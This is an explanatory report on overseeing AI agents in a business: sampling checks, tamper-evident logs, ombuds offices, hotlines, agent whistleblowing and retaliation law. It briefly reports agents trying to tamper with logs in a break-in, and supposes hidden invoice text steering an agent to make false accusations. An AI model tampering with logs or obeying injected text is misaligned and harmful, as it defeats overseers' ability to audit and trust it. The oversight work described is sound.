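No office can repeat every check, but a random sample can reveal a recurring fault. Suppose the AI checker misses 20 double payments each day, and an analyst compares 100 of the day's 9,600 payments with the original bills. If she recognises every duplicate she sees, she has about a 19 per cent chance of finding one on the first day and a 65 per cent chance within five days. At two minutes a payment, the work takes more than three hours a day. It would be sensible for her to examine the largest payments too, and to repeat any check the overseer would rely on to tell the board that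 the agent is safe.

### Logs held by another party

Better checkers cannot help if someone has changed the log. This risk comes from agents as well as managers. METR reported that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with logs.

A firm can protect a log by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the log's contents, every hour and sending it to an outside party, such as its external auditor. If anyone later edits an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. This is cheap, and the outside party learns nothing about the payments. However, restoring a deleted entry requires the outside party to hold a full copy of the log, which costs more to store and gives another company access to suppliers' bank details. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting such protection to the records that support the overseer's conclusions.

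Their highest grade for evidence requires secure hardware that certifies which program produced each record. This makes it much harder for a provider to invent a record, but the certified program may still have behaved badly.

An unaltered log can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that keeps fingerprints of material at 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the material, and in 74 of those cases its software had stopped at exactly the maximum file size. A fingerprint of a shortened file is valid even though the rest of the file is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. Without such a statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains.

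In the accounts department, the export from the payment system might stop at 5,000 rows. The overseer would see only about half of the day's 9,600 payments, yet the fingerprint would match. If the system numbers every payment in sequence and reports the last number separately, she can tell that the rest are missing. Numbering does not reveal an agent that nobody has connected to the log, such as the purchasing team's. monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test a developer's claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents. An overseer can run a similar test by comparing the list of agents her checker reads with the firm's inventory and its list of issued access keys.

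## Ombuds offices and confidential reporting channels

Comparing lists cannot reveal an agent that is missing from all of them, but the people who work beside it probably know it exists. They may also know things that no log contains. In the invented accounts department, somebody deleted the rule that held matching amounts for review, and one clerk heard her manager ask for the change. Because he writes her appraisal and she is not certain that he did anything wrong, she may never mention it unless the firm gives her a safe way to report it.

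### A visit to the ombuds

Suppose she goes to the firm's organizational ombuds. Nobody can require her to go. The ombuds first explains confidentiality and its exceptions. The ombuds may take notes but keeps no permanent record that could identify her. Under the American Bar Association's model act, the office must destroy notes, calendar entries and phone logs promptly and as a standard practice. If the accounts manager later asks whether she came, the ombuds would normally neither confirm nor deny it.

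The two of them then discuss her options, several of which appear in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds* (Rowe and MacAllister, 2025). She could raise the matter with her manager, write a detailed anonymous letter, agree to mediation, or let the ombuds speak to someone with the power to fix the problem. A "generic" approach would address the problem without identifying anyone. For example, the finance chief could remind every team that changes to an agent's instructions need a second person's approval. The ombuds can also tell her where to make a formal complaint. If she decides to do nothing, her manager will not learn that she came.

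The ombuds may break confidentiality if there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm, if a law expressly requires it, or if the office is answering a formal accusation of misconduct against it. The first condition would cover an agent that was sending patients the wrong doses, but rarely one that was making double payments.

Leaders can still learn from visits that stay confidential. If people from three departments mention deleted safeguards in the same quarter, the ombuds can tell the chief executive and the board committee that staff are worried about unreviewed changes to agents. The ombuds can suggest that managers collect data on such changes, but should not write a policy on them, because the office would then have a stake in defending it. In a small firm, even a pattern can identify someone. If only two clerks could have heard the manager's request, the ombuds has to wait for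 similar concerns from elsewhere or describe this one so broadly that leaders may not know where to look.

### The four standards and the alternatives

The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, sets four standards for ombuds work: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Independence means the ombuds reports to the highest possible level and holds no conflicting job. Impartiality means the ombuds takes no one's side, but may argue for a fair process. Informality means the ombuds does not investigate, decide cases or take part in formal procedures.

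Rowe and MacAllister argue that an office cannot keep some of these standards and drop others. An ombuds who investigated complaints for the firm would need case records, which managers and lawyers could then ask for. An ombuds who worked for the compliance department would find it hard to convince the clerk that her name would stay confidential. Rowe and MacAllister write in the profession's own journal, and they rely on reasoning without comparing offices that follow all four standards with offices that don't. Still, the reasoning holds for an overseer of AI agents, because she has to investigate and report and so cannot also promise people that no action will follow from what they tell her.

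| | Organizational ombuds | Classical ombudsman | Compliance hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual users | People inside the organisation | Members of the public with a complaint about a government body | Employees, and sometimes outsiders |
| What follows a complaint | A discussion of options | An investigation and a conclusion, sometimes with public criticism | A case that someone in the firm must assess |
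| Records | No permanent ones that identify visitors | A case file | A case file, with or without the person's name |
| Whether the organisation has formally been told | Generally not | Yes, once the ombudsman takes up the complaint | Yes |

The last row matters if the clerk later needs to prove that she warned the firm. A visit to the ombuds will not help her, because the office does not accept complaints on the firm's behalf and will have destroyed its notes. A hotline report creates that proof and may oblige the firm to respond, but it also starts a process she can't stop. Someone who is unsure what she saw may want to talk to the ombuds first and use the hotline afterwards.

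People often don't know which office to approach. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has a support desk that directs staff to the right place, and in 2024 it sent 47 per cent of its cases to the ombuds.

### Whether ombuds offices work

The United Nations has some of the most detailed figures. Roscher (2025), in *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function in the United Nations system*, examined 28 organisations for the UN's inspection unit, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with 177 people. She compared the number of people who used an ombuds in 2023 with the number who began a formal challenge by asking for a "management evaluation" of a decision. The rates below are calculated from her totals.

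| | Staff | Requests or cases brought to the ombuds, per 1,000 staff | Requests for management evaluation, per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | 36,757 | 55 | 10.9 |
| UNHCR | 16,021 | 40 | 5.6 |
| Five UN funds and programmes | 30,418 | 19 | 2.7 |

Ombuds offices handled five to seven times as many matters as the first formal stage. In the longer version of the review, Roscher calls such figures "compelling evidence" that the offices save money by preventing litigation, while accepting that the caseloads are not entirely comparable. That conclusion goes too far, because many visitors would never have started a formal challenge. The offices also serve contractors, whom the staff totals leave out.

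The rates also provide no evidence that informal help replaces formal challenges. The Secretariat had the most of both per head, and the funds and programmes had the fewest. This is probably because organisations with more conflict have more of each, not because the offices cause disputes. But a single year's figures are not enough to tell what would have happened without an ombuds.

A 2015 UN review found that organisations with no informal way of resolving disputes received on average twice as many grievances a year as those with at least one. But organisations that offer informal resolution may also treat their staff better in other ways. Fewer grievances could also mean that people had given up complaining, so the figure alone cannot show whether informal resolution solved their problems.

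Roscher's interviewees, who included the ombuds themselves, said that more publicity brings in more visitors and eventually reduces formal disputes. The increase in visitors is plausible and easy to check, but nobody in the review made the comparison needed to show that publicity reduces disputes. Almost all this evidence also concerns disputes between staff and their employer, and the UN figures don't show whether an ombuds helps a firm find a faulty AI agent.

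### What a court can make an ombuds disclose

An ombuds can refuse to tell a manager what an employee said, but may have to tell a judge. In the United States, that depends on whether the court recognises a privilege, meaning a right to withhold evidence. Courts reached opposite results in two cases about the same ombuds.

Therese Clemente was an ombuds at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri granted her request to keep both sides in a lawsuit from obtaining what people had told her. The company then laid off a manager, Frank Carman, who sued for age discrimination and asked for her notes. The trial court denied his request, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997).

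The appeals judges began from the principle that courts are entitled to everyone's evidence, so a new privilege needs a strong justification. McDonnell Douglas had offered no evidence that an ombuds resolves disputes better than other methods. The earlier court had noted that the office received about 4,800 communications in roughly six years, but the judges had no context to interpret this number. They also doubted that employees worry much about lawsuits. They thought an employee was more likely to fear that the ombuds favours the company and will repeat everything to management, and that a privilege would not remove that fear.

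This last argument is plausible for the clerk, who mainly wants to keep her name from her manager. It is weaker for the engineer who deleted the rule and could face questions about it in court. The judges accepted that managers would probably be less willing to share damaging information without a privilege, but saw no reason to think managers would confess much to an ombuds even with one. Neither side had data on what visitors would do.

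Other courts may decide differently, and a promise in the firm's charter may not bind an employee who later sues. The American Bar Association drafted its model act partly to address this uncertainty and adopted it unanimously in February 2026. Its joint task force with the International Ombuds Association is now planning how to persuade states to pass the act. In states that haven't passed it, an ombuds should warn visitors that a court might order disclosure. Routinely destroying notes reduces what a court could obtain, but the office would need legal advice before destroying anything relevant to a lawsuit it expects.

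### Closures in 2025 and 2026

A firm can also close the office. Ombuds Blog's *2025 year in review* (2025) lists seven organisations that closed ombuds programmes that year, including the US State Department, Brookhaven National Laboratory and several universities and colleges. Another 36 created or expanded one, down from 58 in 2024 and 72 in 2023. The count of closures is probably too low, because organisations seldom announce them. No private company is on the list, perhaps only because companies close such offices more quietly.

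In December 2024 the State Department was recruiting three more ombuds. Two months later its existing ombuds were on leave while the department dissolved the office, according to Ombuds Blog's *New Administration Ends Department of State Ombuds Program* (2025). Al Majalla's *Trimming the fat?* reports that a later reorganisation plan combined the ombuds function with the civil rights office. Such a merger keeps the ombuds title, but the ombuds will find it harder to stay informal when sharing an office with people who handle formal complaints.

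Other organisations gave ordinary reasons for suspending or closing their ombuds services. Gallaudet University paused its service for lack of money and hoped to reopen it in autumn 2026 (Ombuds Blog, *Gallaudet University Suspends Ombuds Office*, 2025). Mustang News (2025) reported that California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo ended its 15-year-old student service because newer programmes did similar work. These explanations may be true, but an office that keeps no case records is also easy to cut because it has little evidence of what it has achieved.

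Cal Poly Pomona, another California university, reopened its ombuds office in 2025 after a five-year gap and closed it again about seven months later. Students noticed a flyer on the door before the university made any general announcement (Uhlack, 2026, in *Ombuds Office closes again*). Nine days after presenting his work to the Academic Senate, Mark Patterson, who ran the office alone, went to a meeting expecting to discuss its progress and received notice of his removal. The university told him only that he was an at-will employee (Uhlack, 2026, in *Ombuds terminated*). According to a comment on Ombuds Blog (2026), apparently by Patterson himself, he had asked for a charter requiring advance notice and consultation before any closure, but the administration resisted and promised "reasonable steps" instead.

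An ombuds office therefore needs the same protection against closure as the head of agent oversight. The firm should also decide, before any closure, who will destroy the notes and tell current visitors where to go. Otherwise the clerk could learn from a flyer that the one person she confided in has left, and wonder who has the files.

### When more reports are a good sign

Hotlines produce more data than ombuds offices. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) found that companies whose staff made more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements.

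A firm that receives more reports than another may have fewer faults, because the number of reports depends both on how many faults exist and on what share of them people report. Suppose one firm has 100 faults and its staff report 10 per cent of them, while another has 50 faults and its staff report 60 per cent. The first firm receives 10 reports and the second receives 30. The second can also fix more faults before a customer or regulator finds out.

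The main objection, as with the bank studies, is that firms where employees are willing to report problems may also be better run in other ways. Managers who listen to bad news probably also treat customers fairly and check their contracts, and any of these habits could keep a firm out of court. If those habits explain the link, a firm that buys a hotline without changing how its managers behave will gain little. The study is good evidence that a high number of reports shouldn't be treated as a failure, but weaker evidence that increasing the number prevents lawsuits.

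It also seems to conflict with the UN's habit of treating fewer grievances as a success. Both views could be right if early reports lead to repairs and late ones lead to disputes. A board committee should therefore look at more than the total number of reports. It could ask what share investigators confirmed, how long repairs took, and whether reports kept pace with the number of agents. If the firm goes from 10 agents to 40 and still receives five reports a quarter, the agents may have improved, or people may not know where to report problems.

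### Reporting channels at AI companies

AI developers have published little about their own channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports insiders. Its *Call on AI Companies*, from mid-2025, found that only one of the six companies it examined, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy, although all six said they had internal channels and protected people who used them. OpenAI published its policy only after public criticism of agreements that restricted what former staff could say about the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does describe how staff can report breaches of that policy, including a way to bypass the officer in charge.

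AIWI and its allies want companies to publish their reporting policies, including who may report, what they may report and who investigates. They also want companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how far staff trust the system. Employees could then compare companies before they need to report anything. Publication would not prove that a channel works, and AIWI assesses only transparency.

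One insider told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected subtle consequences for using them rather than dismissal. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, so they don't show how common such fears are. AIWI also notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise their concerns internally. This suggests that internal channels matter, but the figure covers only people who eventually reported externally and leaves out employees whose firms fixed the problem.

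California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must also send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. These duties address two common weaknesses of reporting channels, that people hear nothing after making a report and that directors never learn of it.

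However, the channel covers only a narrow set of concerns. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a commentary by two whistleblower lawyers, objects that the act's protection centres on "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. At its present rate, the payment agent would take many thousands of years to do that much harm, and the firm that bought it is not a frontier developer. A firm that uses agents should accept reports about any fault, because the clerk cannot be expected to work out whether the fault she found is large enough.

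### Contractors, suppliers and customers

Suppliers, customers and contractors often notice an agent's mistakes before employees do. A supplier may see that an agent has paid it twice, and a customer may know that the refund agent rejected a valid claim. A contractor who connects agents to the firm's systems may know that one of them has an access key it doesn't need.

In 2015 most UN organisations let only staff use the ombuds, but every organisation that has one now also admits contractors and other affiliated workers. Roscher considers this good practice because these people usually cannot use the formal justice system. A firm could give agency workers and the supplier's engineers the same access, and state in their contracts that reporting to the oversight office does not breach confidentiality. Whether the law protects them against retaliation is a separate question.

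Suppliers and customers need something simpler than an ombuds. Each payment notice or refusal could include a link for reporting a mistake and a reference number that identifies the agent and the transaction. The overseer should receive these reports directly. In the invented firm, she would then have heard about the duplicate payment that a supplier returned in April, which went unnoticed outside the accounts department.

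Opening the channel will bring in ordinary complaints and some false ones. A customer may claim that the agent made an error just to get a refund. The office can group reports by agent and type of decision, check a sample against the logs, and look into any sudden rise. It should also review some refusals that nobody has contested, because some customers never complain.

### Reports made by agents

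An agent may also report wrongdoing. The purchasing agent might notice that the payment agent keeps paying bills twice, or that a manager has approved invoices from a company that does not exist. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a test of how readily language models send such information to compliance staff, officials or the media without a user's instruction.

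Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for AI agents that report on the organisation that made or deployed them. The agent must use an authorised channel and start with internal compliance, unless urgency justifies going straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone then checks that the agent had privileged access to the information, that it alleges real wrongdoing, and that reliable evidence does not contradict it. If the report passes, the system replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, limits who can read the material and opens an investigation. Any other disclosure of secrets through a reporting channel counts as unauthorised. The proposal is a sketch, and nobody has tested it in a firm.

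One of its rules could discourage useful reports. An honest report through the correct channel would count as unauthorised if the evidence contradicted it, even though the agent might be mistaken or a manager might have altered the log. If engineers then adjusted the agent to stop it from making such reports, the overseer would lose a source. It would be better to keep the report and mark it as unconfirmed, since a later report may help explain it.

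For most firms, the safest arrangement is to give agents one internal reporting channel, to the oversight office, and no permission to contact outsiders. Before accusing anybody, a person should check each serious report against records that the agent could not have changed. An agent can misunderstand a legitimate payment, and a dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice that leads it to accuse a competitor. If 200 copies of the agent make the same allegation, the office should treat them as one source, because they may all have made the same mistake.

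An agent has no salary or career to protect, as a human reporter does, but a manager who knows which agent reported him could change its instructions. The firm should therefore hide the agent's identity from him. The overseer, however, needs to know which agent made the report, which model it ran on and what it had been told to do. She can also plant an obvious fault from time to time to see whether agents report it.

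The hardest cases involve employees who confide in an agent. Suppose the clerk tells the firm's chat assistant that she is worried about the deleted rule and asks what she should do. The firm logs the conversation, though she may think it is private, and an assistant with a reporting channel might send her words to the oversight office with her name attached. Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosures about an agent's user as a question of confidentiality, separate from whistleblowing. A firm's assistant should tell her before she goes further that it cannot offer the confidentiality of an ombuds, and give her the ombuds's phone number. It should not forward what she says without her permission, except in emergencies that the firm has explained to staff beforehand.

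## Retaliation against overseers and those who report to them

Suppose the clerk reports the deleted rule and the accounts manager guesses that it was her. Dismissing her would look suspicious and give her something to take to court. It would be safer for him to stop inviting her to planning meetings, give her the dullest supplier accounts and write in her appraisal that she should be more of a team player. Each of these steps is retaliation if he takes it because of her report, but each also has an innocent explanation, so she may never find out his real reason.

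Dismissing or demoting an employee leaves a date, a document and usually a loss that a court can measure. Excluding her from meetings leaves little evidence, and the harm to her career may not appear for years, until she applies for a better job with nothing recent to show. Excluding an overseer also weakens oversight, because she learns about agents from the people who run them. If managers leave her out of the meeting where they decide to connect a payment agent to a new bank account, they hide a risk from her as well as holding back her career.

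### How common retaliation is

In 2026 the trade publication Compliance Week, the blog Radical Compliance and Case IQ, which sells whistleblowing software, surveyed 328 compliance professionals. According to Case IQ, 70 per cent said they had suffered retaliation after raising a concern at some point in their careers, and another 9 per cent thought so but were not certain. About two-thirds of those affected said it had happened more than once. The most common forms were exclusion from meetings, bad-mouthing and unwanted changes in responsibilities, but many described denied bonuses, poor ratings or dismissal. Only 4 per cent of those who reported retaliation said their employer had taken action against the people responsible.

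The 70 per cent figure is probably too high for compliance officers as a whole. The organisers promoted the survey as a study of retaliation, and people who have suffered it have more reason to answer, though one organiser also encouraged those who had not to take part, according to JD Supra's *Compliance into the Weeds*. Case IQ also has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells software to worried employers.

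Surveys of wider groups give lower figures. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44 per cent of US respondents said they had suffered retaliation for reporting misconduct, up from 22 per cent in 2013. EY, an accounting firm, found in a global survey that 16 per cent of employees had faced or witnessed retaliation, compared with four in ten board members. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, so averaging their results would be meaningless, but they suggest that an overseer should expect some retaliation during her career.

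Fear of retaliation can stop people from reporting problems even when nobody has threatened them. In the compliance survey, 48 per cent said that this fear had stopped them from raising an issue at least once. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a law firm's poll of more than 1,000 Americans, found that a third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. A firm that punishes one clerk may therefore lose reports from everyone who hears about it.

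### Who exposes corporate fraud and what it costs them

The best-known study of whistleblowers examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. An early version, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), found that employees exposed 19 per cent of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16 per cent), the media (14 per cent), auditors (14 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets (6 per cent). People and bodies with an explicit mandate to look for fraud exposed only 35 per cent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

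Other studies put whistleblowers' share higher. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite figures of 40 per cent for whistleblowers and 16.5 per cent for internal audits. The share evidently depends on which frauds researchers count, and they cannot count frauds that nobody exposed.

In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower claimed they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered, according to a passage quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007). The figure leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous, and it concerns large frauds that became public, which threaten a company far more than a fault in an invoice agent. Still, several people at each company knew about at least part of the fraud, and most of them kept quiet.

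In the 2009 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues explain who reports fraud partly by access to information and partly by money and reputation. US law offers people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. A firm could conclude that an employee needs unusual courage to report a problem if doing so harms her prospects and brings her nothing.

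### How a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It forbids listed companies to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against employees because they reported certain kinds of wrongdoing. An employee first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, generally within 180 days. If the department has not issued a final decision after another 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court. Her claim then depends on four questions:

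1. **Did she make a protected report?** She must have reported something she reasonably believed to be fraud or a breach of securities law. She does not have to be right, and telling a supervisor is enough.
2. **Did the employer know?** Someone involved in the decision must have known or suspected that she made the report. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but also makes this step harder to prove if her manager guesses correctly.
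3. **Did the report contribute to the harm?** She must show that it was more likely than not a "contributing factor". It need not have been the main one. Useful evidence includes close timing or a sudden fall in her appraisals.
4. **Would the employer have done the same anyway?** If she succeeds so far, the employer can still win by proving this with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than she had to meet.

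The fourth step helps her a great deal, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own decisions. But her claim could fail at the first step. The act probably protects her if she works for a listed company and reports that the accounts manager hid the double payments, so that the company overstated its profits to investors. If she does her job equally well but reports only that the agent pays some bills twice by mistake, the act may not protect her, because a mistake is not fraud.

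### Fourteen years of Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray joined the Swiss bank UBS in 2011 as a research strategist covering bonds backed by commercial mortgages. US rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their strategies. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) recounts that the supervisor told him not to alienate the trading desk and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

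A jury found for Murray in 2017, and the trial court awarded him $903,300. The Second Circuit federal appeals court set the verdict aside in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that an employee must show that the report contributed to the harm but need not show that the employer acted out of ill will.

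A manager can retaliate against an overseer without malice. The accounts manager may like her and sincerely believe that the department would work better without her. But if he wants her gone because she reported the double payments, removing her is still retaliation.

The Supreme Court left open exactly what "contributing factor" means. The trial judge had told jurors that it was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges found this too broad and set the verdict aside again. In their view, a report must help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affects how the company carries out the dismissal, even if it is not a reason for it.

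The distinction is sensible in that example, but difficult to apply to quieter forms of retaliation. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether a person could contribute to the decision "inactively", by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". Many overseers could face this. In a round of job cuts, an overseer can lose her job without anyone arguing for it if the managers who would normally defend her say nothing.

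Murray appealed to the Supreme Court again, arguing in his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other federal appeals courts had adopted the broader definition. The Second Circuit had replied that only three of the decisions he cited concerned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit*, 2025). The narrower definition therefore still applies in the Second Circuit, which includes New York's financial industry.

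The trial judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, and the parties settled three weeks later (Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026)). By then the dispute had lasted 14 years. Murray had won a jury verdict and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, but neither had given him a final judgment.

### How often claimants win

Few claimants reach a jury. OSHA recorded 803 outcomes for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the financial years 2018 to 2023. It found retaliation in nine cases (about 1 per cent) and dismissed 466 (58 per cent), while 156 (19 per cent) were settled. Complainants took 89 cases to federal court and withdrew 83. Across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA also found in the complainant's favour in about 1 per cent of cases.

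If every settlement counts as a success, about one complainant in five got something from the process, so it would be wrong to conclude that 99 per cent lose. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases before OSHA rules on them, so settlements probably include many people who would have won. Other complaints may have been weak. OSHA's figures do not show how much money complainants received, or whether those who went to court did better there.

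Many claims have also failed on technicalities. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

Investigators are also short of time. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while complaints rose, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. The Labor Department's budget proposal for 2027 would move 38 of those employees to a new office that would handle Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, among others.

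### When reporting problems is the job

An overseer who reports a fault may have less legal protection than a clerk who does, because her employer can argue that reporting faults is her job and not whistleblowing. Some US courts have accepted this argument under certain employment laws. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director warned her company that it might be breaking the law on overtime pay, and lost her job about two weeks later. The appeals court held that the law did not protect her, because she had given the warning as part of her ordinary work and had not stepped outside her role to make a complaint against the company.

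This has some logic. A compliance officer may report dozens of possible breaches a year, and if every report were protected, her employer could hardly dismiss her without facing a lawsuit. Employers also need to know when an employee has stopped advising them and started opposing them.

But the rule withdraws protection from the people who are most likely to find faults. It also gives an overseer who wants protection a reason to go over her manager's head or to a regulator instead of following the firm's own procedure. The risk of endless lawsuits is smaller than it looks, because an employer can still defend a dismissal by showing that it would have happened without the report. Courts should therefore ask whether an overseer was punished for a report, and ignore whether making it was part of her job.

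The law is moving unevenly in that direction. In 2010, a Labor Department review board rejected the restriction for Sarbanes-Oxley claims in a case about an internal auditor at Morgan Stanley. California's general whistleblower law expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's duties. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to do the same, because safety researchers and people who test models for dangerous behaviour routinely raise concerns as part of their work.

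The SEC separately restricts whistleblower rewards, which can be 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Most employees can qualify by going to the SEC as soon as they discover a fraud. Those whose main duties are compliance or internal audit must generally report it internally first and wait 120 days, according to National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*. There are exceptions, such as when an immediate report is necessary to prevent serious financial harm to the company or its investors.

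Without the waiting period, an auditor could find a fraud on company time, keep it from the directors and collect millions for reporting it elsewhere. Managers would then have good reason to stop showing auditors anything. The wait also gives the firm time to correct the problem, but a dishonest firm can use that time to destroy evidence or push the auditor out. An AI agent can also repeat an error many times during the wait. The payment agent would make 11,520 double payments in 120 days, although the SEC would take an interest only if the firm had misled its investors about them.

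The waiting period is easier to defend than the rule on stepping outside one's role, because it delays a reward without weakening protection from retaliation. The waiting period may not apply to every overseer of AI agents. An overseer in internal audit would clearly have to wait, but it is less clear whether compliance is the main duty of an overseer in an engineering department. A firm should tell her which rule it thinks applies and suggest that she check with her own lawyer.

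### Protection for AI staff in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects "covered employees", meaning employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes injury or death. The act reverses the usual gap in protection, because it covers people whose job is to report problems but seems to leave out an ordinary engineer who notices one. It protects covered employees only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Ganz and Koch object that the act counts only dangers that arise in certain listed ways, although new AI systems may cause harm in other ways.

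The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers a much wider group, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. Once a person shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify it. Those who receive a report must acknowledge it within seven days and respond within about three months. The AI Act places some duties on firms that use AI, especially for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants, though the EU is phasing these in. The directive would protect an overseer who reports a breach of those duties, but not one who reports double payments to a supplier, because these do not breach the AI Act.

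The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in July 2026, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of federal offences connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, and of some serious dangers to public safety, health or national security. Whistleblowers who won a retaliation claim could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Employers could not use arbitration agreements to keep whistleblowers out of court.

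Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several gaps. A report of a danger would be protected only if the employer had failed to "appropriately respond", so a firm could point to almost any response as a defence. Reporting a breach of a state AI law would not in itself be protected, although states have passed most of the country's AI rules. The bill would also not cover researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer.

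| Law | Who can claim protection | What they must report | Overseers at firms that only use agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Left out |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered for the duties that the act places on users |
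| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal offences and serious dangers connected with AI | Apparently covered, but few ordinary faults would qualify |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in the state | Suspected breaches of law | Covered, even when reporting is part of the job |

General employment law is the main protection for most overseers at firms that buy agents. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns companies that people who lose their jobs after raising concerns about AI safeguards may sue under state laws in California and New York. But these laws mainly protect reports of illegal or dangerous conduct, so they may not cover a report that an agent is wasting the firm's money. A firm that wants employees to report such faults has to offer the protection itself.

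### What a firm can add

The simplest addition is for a director to review any serious action against an overseer, or against someone who has brought her a report, before it takes effect. The rules on removing the head of agent oversight do not protect her analysts or the clerk. A member of the board committee could read the manager's reasons for any dismissal, demotion, pay cut, unwanted transfer or poor appraisal, and compare them with records from before the report. Loss of access to the firm's systems should also count as a serious action, because an overseer cannot work without that access.

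However, a special review could reveal who made a confidential report. If the manager submits five appraisals and only the clerk's goes to a director, he will know the clerk made the report. The director should therefore review every serious action in a department for a year or two after a report about it. In a department of 20 people, that might mean reading a handful of files a year. The review will work best against open retaliation, because managers don't ask permission for subtler kinds, such as leaving someone out of a meeting.

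A firm can also promise in its contracts to carry the burden of proof. If an overseer or reporter suffers one of the listed harms within a set period, the firm would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Ganz and Koch recommend that the law presume retaliation for 90 days after a report, as a California statute does. Ninety days is too short for a firm that appraises staff once a year, because a manager can wait until the next appraisal to retaliate. Two years would be better. The contract could define "contributing factor" to include a manager's refusal to defend someone because of her report, which would answer the question that troubled Murray's jury.

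The obvious drawback of protecting people who file reports is that a poor performer who expects a bad appraisal might file one to protect herself. A firm that has kept honest records can usually show that her problems began before the report. It will still keep some weak employees longer than it would like, but losing reports from good ones would probably do it more harm.

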